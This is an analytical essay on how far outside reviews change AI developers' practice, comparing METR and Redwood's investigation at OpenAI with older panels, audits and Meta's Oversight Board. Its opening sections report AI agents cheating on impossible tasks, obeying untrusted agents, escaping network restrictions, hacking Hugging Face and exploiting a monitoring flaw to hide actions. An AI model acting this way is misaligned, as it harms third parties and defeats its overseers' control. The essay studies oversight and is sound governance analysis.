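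OpenAI also set a narrow period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. This left out the agents' earlier message boards, which began in May, and the days after July 13, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

Those limits kept the outsiders from examining the main governance question. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand that agents were communicating this way, and the tests resumed. A governance reviewer would have asked who knew about the May observation, whom they told and why nobody stopped the tests. The public has only OpenAI's account of this, and in August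 the company was still reviewing what had gone wrong.

### How the investigators got more data

OpenAI originally allowed two days on site. The three investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during the visit. In their first draft, they warned that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how much was missing.

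OpenAI invited the reviewers back for two more days. They proposed a much fuller dataset, but OpenAI said it would take substantial time to assemble, and they agreed to continue without it as long as they could describe the gap. After the second visit, they estimated that their transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the calculation, got roughly 30%, and invited them back for a third visit, providing about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. By the end, they believed their transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and 13.

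This is a clear case of outsiders getting OpenAI to do something it had first declined to do. Their right to describe the scope and terms of their work probably helped, because OpenAI would have gained little from an independent report whose writers had seen less than a third of the evidence. But they changed only the investigation, and OpenAI still chose the questions and dates.

The investigators also could not run the main model behind the attack, which was an internal research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test how the model would behave in a slightly different situation, which would have been the natural way to check their explanations.

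Wijk and colleagues also had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to its models, mainly for this analysis.

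OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. For example, the private version of the investigators' report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI based its report partly on the investigators' work but did not show them the report before publication.

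### What OpenAI changed, and why

OpenAI made far larger changes after the break-in than after any of the reviews in the previous section. The table lists the most likely cause of each change.

| Change in 2026 | Level | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation and wider monitoring of research, announced August 18 | Procedure and budget | The break-in, OpenAI's own investigation and a more capable model |
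| Two-week training pause, with the largest planned run on hold, announced August 18 | Decision to delay | The same |
| New rules for escalating warnings and stopping runs, announced August 26 | Procedure | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Training against cheating on impossible tasks and obeying strangers, announced August 26 | Procedure | OpenAI's own investigation, perhaps with help from METR and Redwood |
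| Repairs to the monitoring system, made public October 22 | Procedure | A separate METR and Redwood review |
| Second training pause in September, then training without live internet access | Decision to delay, then procedure | A new incident on September 20 |
| Embedded assessors, promised September 12 and signed November 16 | Structure | Public pressure and a rival's promise |
| Safety cases and a safety review between stages, described November 18 | Procedure | Unclear; OpenAI links its stricter requirements to the July break-in |

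OpenAI tightened its research safeguards before METR and Redwood published anything. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the change to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. The timing doesn't rule out some influence from METR and Redwood, because OpenAI had been reading their drafts since August 1. But their reviews did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI had itself found the most obvious gap, which was that it was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

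OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company also reported great cost and delays to its research. This bears on the theory that developers in a close race refuse advice that would slow them down, because OpenAI accepted a delay after a serious incident even though no outside reviewer is known to have requested it. In the earlier inequality, the break-in raised both the benefit of safer practice to OpenAI and the harm it would suffer if it were seen to do nothing.

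The outside report most plausibly influenced OpenAI's alignment training. METR and Redwood described how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and how they followed requests from other agents they had no reason to trust. OpenAI announced new training on both problems. But its own analysis had reached the same diagnosis, finding that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI had also asked METR and Redwood to consider whether the test contributed to the behaviour, so it may have suspected that it did before they started.

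A less famous pilot review, separate from the Hugging Face investigation, has a stronger claim to have changed practice. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards.

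The reviewers described these flaws as new, so OpenAI was probably not about to fix them anyway. The evidence is still incomplete because METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, the public saw only a broad summary, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot. Even so, this small, little-publicized technical review produced a more traceable change than the famous investigation did.

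The autumn pause had a different trigger. On September 20, an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company suspended its most advanced training for the rest of the month. The incident also tested an August rule under which OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitors detected the breach after about 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The rule may not have applied if the alert had a lower rating. Either way, OpenAI had to revise its procedures again, and a review that counted the August rule as an adopted safeguard would have overstated how well it worked.

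Before resuming training without live internet access, OpenAI had its own AI agents search for other ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. That search and the September breach explain the new policy better than a report about one week in July does. Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports.

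The embedded assessors came from a promise Altman made on September 12, shortly after Anthropic made a similar one and amid wide public alarm about AI. The two summer reviews may have made the promise easier to make, since they had shown that outsiders could work inside OpenAI without stopping research. OpenAI later described the programme as a way to deepen such work and to support its commitments under the White House accord.

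Safety cases are the hardest change to explain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI introduced them alongside other requirements that it says date from the July break-in, and says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Holding back a model is a fourth-level change, and neither METR nor Redwood published a recommendation to do so.

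METR and Redwood also gave the public an independent account of hundreds of agents joining the attack, which probably added to the alarm that preceded Altman's promise. If so, their report changed OpenAI indirectly, by making it more damaging for the company to appear careless. Nobody can say how much the report added to the alarm, because the incident was already front-page news.

### Three dismissals

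Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which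 he denied. Wang warned that anyone still at the company who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

OpenAI denies this. Associated Press (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In statements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The company added that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

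An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to decide who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the researcher sincerely believes that reason is a pretext. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, a month after the WilmerHale review ended. No evidence links those dismissals to the review.

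The effect on later reviews doesn't depend much on which account is true. If an employee whose job was to talk to METR can lose that job over how he did it, and his colleagues don't know what he did wrong, they are safest saying very little.

Reviewers lose a lot of information when that happens. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data it gave them. A log can show that an agent reached the internet in May, but it usually won't show that an engineer noticed, mentioned it to a manager and was told the tests had to continue.

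Fear among staff can greatly reduce the chance that a reviewer learns of a problem. Suppose that five people at Larkfield, the invented developer, know that managers ignored a warning, and that each has a 40% chance of telling a reviewer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, it falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In practice, frightened colleagues influence each other, so the reviewer's chances could be worse. The reviewer would also be unable to tell whether interviews were quiet because staff were afraid or because the company had nothing to hide.

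Clear written permission to talk would help. OpenAI's lists of approved staff may reassure the people on them, but do little for an employee who has seen something wrong and isn't on a list.

### METR and Anthropic's own incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests, because a configuration error had left a connection to the internet open. Anthropic described this as closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure. It promised closer monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside testing partners, according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

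On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the relevant test sessions. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic also announced it had engaged METR to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can agree to extend. If METR began at once, that period ended in early November. METR's work started with the September announcement, so neither the discovery of the four incidents nor the fixes Anthropic promised in July can be results of it.

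Anthropic's terms are broader than those OpenAI gave METR and Redwood for their six days. Anthropic said that METR would have transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees would be allowed to share confidential information. METR could therefore check whether Claude behaved similarly in other tests, a question about a wider pattern that OpenAI's agreement excluded. If Claude did, a configuration error would no longer be enough to explain the incidents.

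## Standing panels and company audits: the longer record

METR's published reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic began only in 2025, so they can't yet show whether a company keeps a change once attention has moved elsewhere. Several technology companies appointed outside panels or commissioned audits between 2016 and 2021, and the records of some of these now cover five years or more. None of these outsiders studied catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but most examined how a company set and applied its own rules, which is closer to a governance review than checking a risk report is.

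### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In July 2016, DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, appointed nine unpaid outsiders to scrutinise its health unit, which worked with Britain's National Health Service. The panel had a broad mandate to judge whether the unit was acting in the public interest. It published a report each year and had a budget from DeepMind, part of which it spent on its own legal advice and security testing.

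The unit's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of kidney injury. On July 3, 2017, Britain's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind admitted that it had thought too much about clinicians and too little about patients and the public. The panel's first report came out two days later and made a similar criticism. DeepMind promised to involve patients more, but the regulator and the press were also complaining that week, so it is hard to tell how much the panel contributed.

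In its second report, in June 2018, the panel went further and asked how far DeepMind Health could keep its promises if Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, told it to do something else. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The panel closed because DeepMind had designed it for a British unit, not a global business. The reviewers had identified the right danger, but the company could remove them just when their question became urgent. Google withdrew Streams in 2021.

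### Axon's board and Google's council

Companies often call such a panel an ethics board. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* uses the term for any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so an outsider can't tell from the name alone what powers the members have.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an advisory board on AI in 2018. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon publicly agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. The company gave up a possible product, which is more than METR is known to have obtained from any developer. But the sacrifice was fairly small, because Axon had not yet launched the feature and would have had trouble defending its accuracy.

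In 2022, the board voted privately, eight to four, against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced despite the vote that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and wide public criticism led Axon to pause the project within days of announcing it.

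The 2019 promise also ended, after six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list. A review that counted the face recognition advice as adopted in 2019 would now be out of date.

Google's attempt was much shorter. On March 26, 2019, it named eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council on April 4, before it had met, so it never gave any advice. The episode shows that staff can bring down a panel they consider illegitimate, even when its powers are only advisory.

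### Meta's civil rights audit

Facebook (now Meta) commissioned a civil rights audit in May 2018 after pressure from campaigners and members of Congress. Laura Murphy, a former senior official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led the audit. The auditors published three reports on advertising, elections, hate speech and the company's staffing.

In their last report, in July 2020, the auditors credited Facebook with some progress but strongly criticised its decision to leave up posts by President Trump about voting by mail. They thought the posts broke Facebook's rules against voter suppression. Facebook did not remove them, but it did create a senior civil rights role, a structural change the auditors had sought, and filled it the following January.

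Meta published a follow-up in November 2021. By its own count, it had carried out 65 of 117 recommendations and commitments, or 56%, with 42 more under way, eight under evaluation and two rejected. The reply was unusually detailed, but the audit had ended, so the auditors were no longer there to check it.

Some later decisions also went against the audit's direction. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the company dropped restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on referring to women as property. A company can carry out a recommendation in full and later reverse it when its leaders' priorities change.

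### An audit seen from inside

Meta's follow-up reveals little about how staff experience an audit. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) gives a closer view, based on 12 months of observing AstraZeneca, a large pharmaceutical company, as it prepared for and underwent an outside audit of its use of AI.

An *ethics-based audit* compares an organisation's conduct with stated moral principles. AstraZeneca had published its principles in 2020, including fairness, transparency and accountability. The auditors examined both the company's governance of AI and individual AI projects. The researchers followed the company's internal activities instead of grading the AI themselves.

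They found that the hardest problems were ordinary management problems:

- **Common standards.** AstraZeneca's divisions had a lot of freedom, and a rule that suited drug researchers did not necessarily suit a sales team.
- **Scope.** The company had to decide which of its many software systems counted as AI before anybody could audit them.
- **Communication.** Staff needed to know what the new principles required of them and why their work had to change.
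- **Outcomes.** The company could record that a team had followed a process more easily than it could show that the result was more ethical.

The study is limited as evidence of influence. It followed one willing company, AstraZeneca, which helped to fund Mökander's doctoral research. The auditors' report does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare its recommendations with later changes. As far as the study shows, the auditors did not ask AstraZeneca to drop or delay a drug.

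### The Oversight Board's two jobs

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest published record of non-binding advice to a technology company. Meta announced the Board in 2018, and the members chose their first cases in October 2020. The 21 members come from many countries and do two jobs that news reports often treat as one.

The Oversight Board rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. These rulings bind Meta under the Board's charter, and the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* states that Meta has honoured them. In 2024, the Board received 558,235 appeals but issued only 65 decisions.

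The Board's second job is to recommend changes to Meta's general rules or to how it enforces them. Meta may refuse these recommendations, but it has promised to answer each one publicly within 60 days. Only this second job resembles an invited, non-binding review, so Meta's good record on the Board's binding rulings doesn't show that it follows advice. The contrast between the two also doesn't prove that Meta follows the rulings because they are binding, since restoring one post takes almost no effort, while a recommendation may require new software or retraining thousands of moderators.

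Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table last updated on June 5, 2026, lists the five responses Meta chooses from when it answers a recommendation: implementing in full, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, and no further action.

On May 8, 2026, Meta replied to seven of the Board's recommendations, most of them about AI-generated content. It accepted none in full. It agreed to carry out three in part, including better detection tools and invisible watermarks on content made with its own AI. It was still assessing the feasibility of two, said it already did one, and refused to create a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. The adoption rate ranges from zero to six out of seven, depending on whether partial promises, feasibility studies and existing work count as adoption.

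### Who counts, and what they count

The Board itself tracks how Meta responds to its recommendations, through a committee of members and a data team that use public information and internal evidence from the company. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains that they first grade Meta's reply on whether it covers every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits to action. A reply that does all three is "comprehensive". They then track the recommendation's progress using categories that separate changes outsiders can confirm from changes Meta only reports.

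The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives the position on August 18, 2025, when the Board had made 317 recommendations.

| Status, as judged by the Board | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
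| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

Outsiders can therefore confirm at least partial implementation of 107 recommendations, or 34%. The Board's headline figure was 74%, because it added work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. (The first four rows actually come to 77%, and all seven add up to 315. The report does not explain either difference.)

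Later accounts have reported the headline figure less precisely. In its five-year report, the Board wrote that Meta "has implemented 75%" of its recommendations, without mentioning that the similar figure in the annual report included unfinished work. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* repeated the 75% as the share Meta had ultimately implemented. Readers who saw only those accounts would think Meta had already made three in four of the recommended changes.

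Meta uses an even looser measure. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that it had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that it had committed to implementing 80% of them or to exploring whether it could. Both organisations benefit from a high number, because Meta wants to look responsible and the Board wants to show that its model works. The 34% is more trustworthy than the other figures because it depends least on either organisation's word.

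It may also be too low. Some changes take years, and Meta may make others without leaving a public trace. The number of recommendations confirmed as fully or partly implemented rose from 75 to 107 between one annual report and the next. An adoption rate measured a few months after a review, like those available for METR's work, could also miss later changes.

Completion rates also differ by the kind of change recommended. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta sorts 89 recommendations by subject and status. It marks eight of the 16 on transparency as complete, seven of the 30 on enforcement and six of the 43 on policy. This fits the prediction that companies adopt easy fixes more often, since publishing an explanation is usually easier than rewriting a rule. However, the policy recommendations may simply be newer, since Meta lists 34 of them as in progress.

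### What the recommendations changed

Some confirmed changes affected many people. In early 2025, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious offence by completing a short lesson about the rules. The Board had urged the company to find alternatives to such penalties. Over three months, nearly three million people started the lesson and more than 80% finished it.

The Board has also measured effects on speech. Meta used to remove many posts containing "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", when they referred to people it had designated as dangerous. The Board recommended a narrower rule, and Meta adopted most of that advice. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the Board's data team then found that the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%. The team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, without a control group. War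 in the Middle East could have changed how often people used the word, so the new rule may not explain all of the increase.

The Board's effect on Meta's AI labels is hard to isolate. On February 5, 2024, in a decision about an altered video of President Biden, the Board recommended that Meta label manipulated content instead of removing it. The next day, Meta announced that it would label AI-generated images from other companies' tools, a policy it had almost certainly begun designing before the decision. In April, it announced a broader policy that also covered video and audio, and credited the Board's advice. The Board probably had more influence on the scope of the labels than on whether Meta introduced them.

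The most detailed dispute concerned *cross-check*, a system that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. A whistleblower had exposed it. The Board found that harmful posts could stay up for days while awaiting review, and made 32 recommendations. Meta adopted 26 at least partly, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. Meta later told the Board that the resolution time for 90% of the tasks in the queue had fallen by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

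Meta refused to publicly name the politicians, state actors and businesses on the list. Naming them would have embarrassed the company's most valuable users, a risk it did not face in clearing a backlog. The faster reviews are still a real change in procedure, though the figures come from Meta and the whistleblower deserves some of the credit.

### When Meta changed direction

In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that it did so without the Board's input. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checking groups and rights groups then called on the Board to resign together, arguing that Meta had abandoned any pretence of oversight.

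The members stayed, and in April they criticised the changes as hasty and made 17 recommendations, which Meta answered in June. Two of the recommendations were that Meta remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy and that it examine how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people. Nearly a year later, Meta's table still listed both as "assessing feasibility".

Deleting one word from a policy can't require a year of technical study. A duty to reply to recommendations should expose refusals, but Meta can avoid refusing a recommendation by continuing to assess it, and recommendations still under assessment count towards its 80%. A deadline for Meta's final answer would be harder to evade than a deadline for its first reply.

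Meta and the Board next disagreed about delaying the launch of Community Notes outside the United States. Meta had asked the Board where to introduce the system, in which users add context to misleading posts. The Board advised Meta to hold it back where the notes might cause harm, and elsewhere to stagger or postpone the launch until tests showed that the safeguards worked. On June 5, 2026, Meta said it would follow this guidance in part.

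By September, Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded with a statement on September 10 (Oversight Board, 2026). The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that they called the notes an inadequate substitute and urged Meta to keep the fact-checkers as well. Because this is a test rather than a full launch, Meta may still be following part of the Board's advice. If Meta drops the fact-checkers anyway, that will be a clearer measure of the Board's influence than another improved notification.

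### Three differences between the cases

The table compares the cases by whether the company replied in public, whether the reviewers could publish, and whether their advice threatened a product. Axon appears twice because its two disputes ended differently.

| Case | Public reply | Reviewers' power to publish | Threat to a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health, 2016–18 | Yes | Annual reports | Indirect: the panel questioned the unit's ties to Alphabet |
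| Axon, face recognition, 2019 | Yes, accepted | Published its report | A feature not yet on sale |
| Axon, Taser drones, 2022 | Announced the project despite the vote, then paused it | Members went public when they resigned | Yes, a planned product |
| Google's council, 2019 | No advice to answer | Never used; Google had planned a summary | No |
| Meta's civil rights audit, 2018–20 | Yes, with a count in 2021 | Three public reports | Little; the hardest dispute was over a president's posts |
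| Oversight Board's recommendations, since 2021 | Required within 60 days | Publishes its own decisions and tracker | Sometimes, as with Community Notes |
| AstraZeneca, 2021 | None found | Researchers published a case study | None reported |

Publishing unwelcome advice doesn't by itself make a company accept it. The civil rights auditors and the Oversight Board could both publish, and Meta still refused some of their main requests. Publicity worked best at Axon in 2022, when most of the AI ethics board resigned to generate it, which reviewers can do only once.

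The companies accepted advice with commercial consequences mainly when the product was not yet earning money or was already under attack. Competition does not obviously explain most of the refusals. Meta's largest reversal came as a new president took office, and CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* notes that many people saw it as an attempt to align with his administration. These are only a few famous cases, two of them at Meta, so they can't show how often companies in general follow such advice.

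### What Board members propose for AI developers

Members of the Board have recently begun to offer it as a model for AI. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, urged frontier AI developers to create independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, they want such a body to have:

- money the company cannot take back
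- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause
- a defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act within it
- published decisions with reasons
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both

They also want an outside standard that the company cannot change when it becomes inconvenient. The Board uses international human rights law. An AI developer could use the same law or a charter it had committed to in advance.

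Yoshino and Lemos apply these tests to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They call it innovative and acknowledge that directors it appointed now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. But they object that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders can override the trust through powers that are poorly understood. The Oversight Board followed in October with *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers.

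Most of this goes beyond non-binding review, because some of the body's decisions would bind the company. The duty to reply is the easiest part to copy. METR already publishes recommendations to developers, and a promise by developers to answer each one within 60 days would add little work. It would also be sensible to set a date by which the company must say yes or no, given the experience with "assessing feasibility".

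### Objections to the Board as a model

Yoshino and Lemos belong to the kind of institution they recommend, and they admit that it is far from perfect. The Board still needs Meta's cooperation to get information. Its funding is more secure, because Meta cannot withdraw money already in the Board's trust, but Meta can decide not to add more. Social Media Today, citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that Meta considered abandoning the Board before agreeing in May 2026 to provide another $13 million, enough to fund it through 2028. Needing Meta to renew its funding gives the Board some reason to be selective about when it challenges the company.

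Reviewing AI developers also differs from the Board's work on content moderation. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, as Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake. The Board can explain its reasoning in public, but a full account of why a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. Human rights law also sets no threshold for how much such help is too much. Speed is another problem, since sixty days for a reply is far longer than the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for carrying out METR's advice on gpt-oss.

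The Board's defenders can reply that its structure matters more than the subject it reviews. A developer could keep dangerous details private and still publish the recommendation and its response. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, argue that AI companies should learn from social media's mistakes before repeating them. But they also write that scandals forced the platforms to take safety seriously, which suggests that a company may not accept a body like the Board until something goes badly wrong.

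The Board hoped that other platforms would accept oversight like Meta's, but after five years none had, so Meta alone bears the cost of the arrangement. In July 2026, the Board published a study of how ten AI models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered requests for political criticism. It found that the models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board has no formal way to influence those companies and that none besides Meta has publicly shown interest in working with it.

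## Experiments and industry studies: paid auditors and self-regulation

Nobody can observe what Meta would have done without its Oversight Board, or what Anthropic would have done without METR. Some studies of other industries come closer to isolating the effect of an outside check, because they compare companies that had one with similar companies that didn't. The checks range from measuring factory chimney emissions to examining how managers run a nuclear plant, and only the second is much like a governance review.

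### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and recommended ways to control them.

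Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

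The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant.
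3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits *backchecks*.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, but the backchecks found 59% of the plants above it. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

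Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the result isn't explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from a network that several of the researchers belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The size of the estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

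The dirtiest plants responded most because they were the main ones at risk of severe penalties after an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

### What an AI reviewer could borrow

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Paying auditors from a pool does little good if the plant can still pick a lenient one, and the same is true of assigning auditors at random if the fee doesn't cover the work.

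Credit ratings provide weaker evidence on the effect of who pays. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by those companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

METR already takes no fees, but developers still choose it, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of its work. Gujarat's reform suggests that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. In 2015, the state began using software to assign auditors at random everywhere, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit, according to J-PAL. An AI developer could likewise pay a set price for a review if somebody else chose the reviewer. This would work better with more reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

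Backchecks might be easier to copy. Suppose a reviewer interviews 20 people at Larkfield, the invented developer, and plays down what five of them said. A second team then repeats four of the 20 interviews, chosen at random. The team has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five, so a reviewer who expected the check would have a good reason to report all 20 accurately.

However, a second interview is a much weaker check than a second pollution reading. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people using the same equipment should get similar results. No such number defines whether a safety committee had enough influence over a release, and an engineer may honestly give two interviewers different answers.

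A bigger difference is that the law required Gujarat's audits, and the regulator could close a plant because of the results. Neither is true of an invited review of an AI developer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers report more truthfully when the company doesn't choose or pay them and is itself checked, but much weaker evidence that companies will voluntarily act on truthful reports. The researchers measured emissions, not how many of the auditors' recommendations the plants followed.

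### The chemical industry's promise

Unlike Gujarat's audits, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was voluntary. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership.

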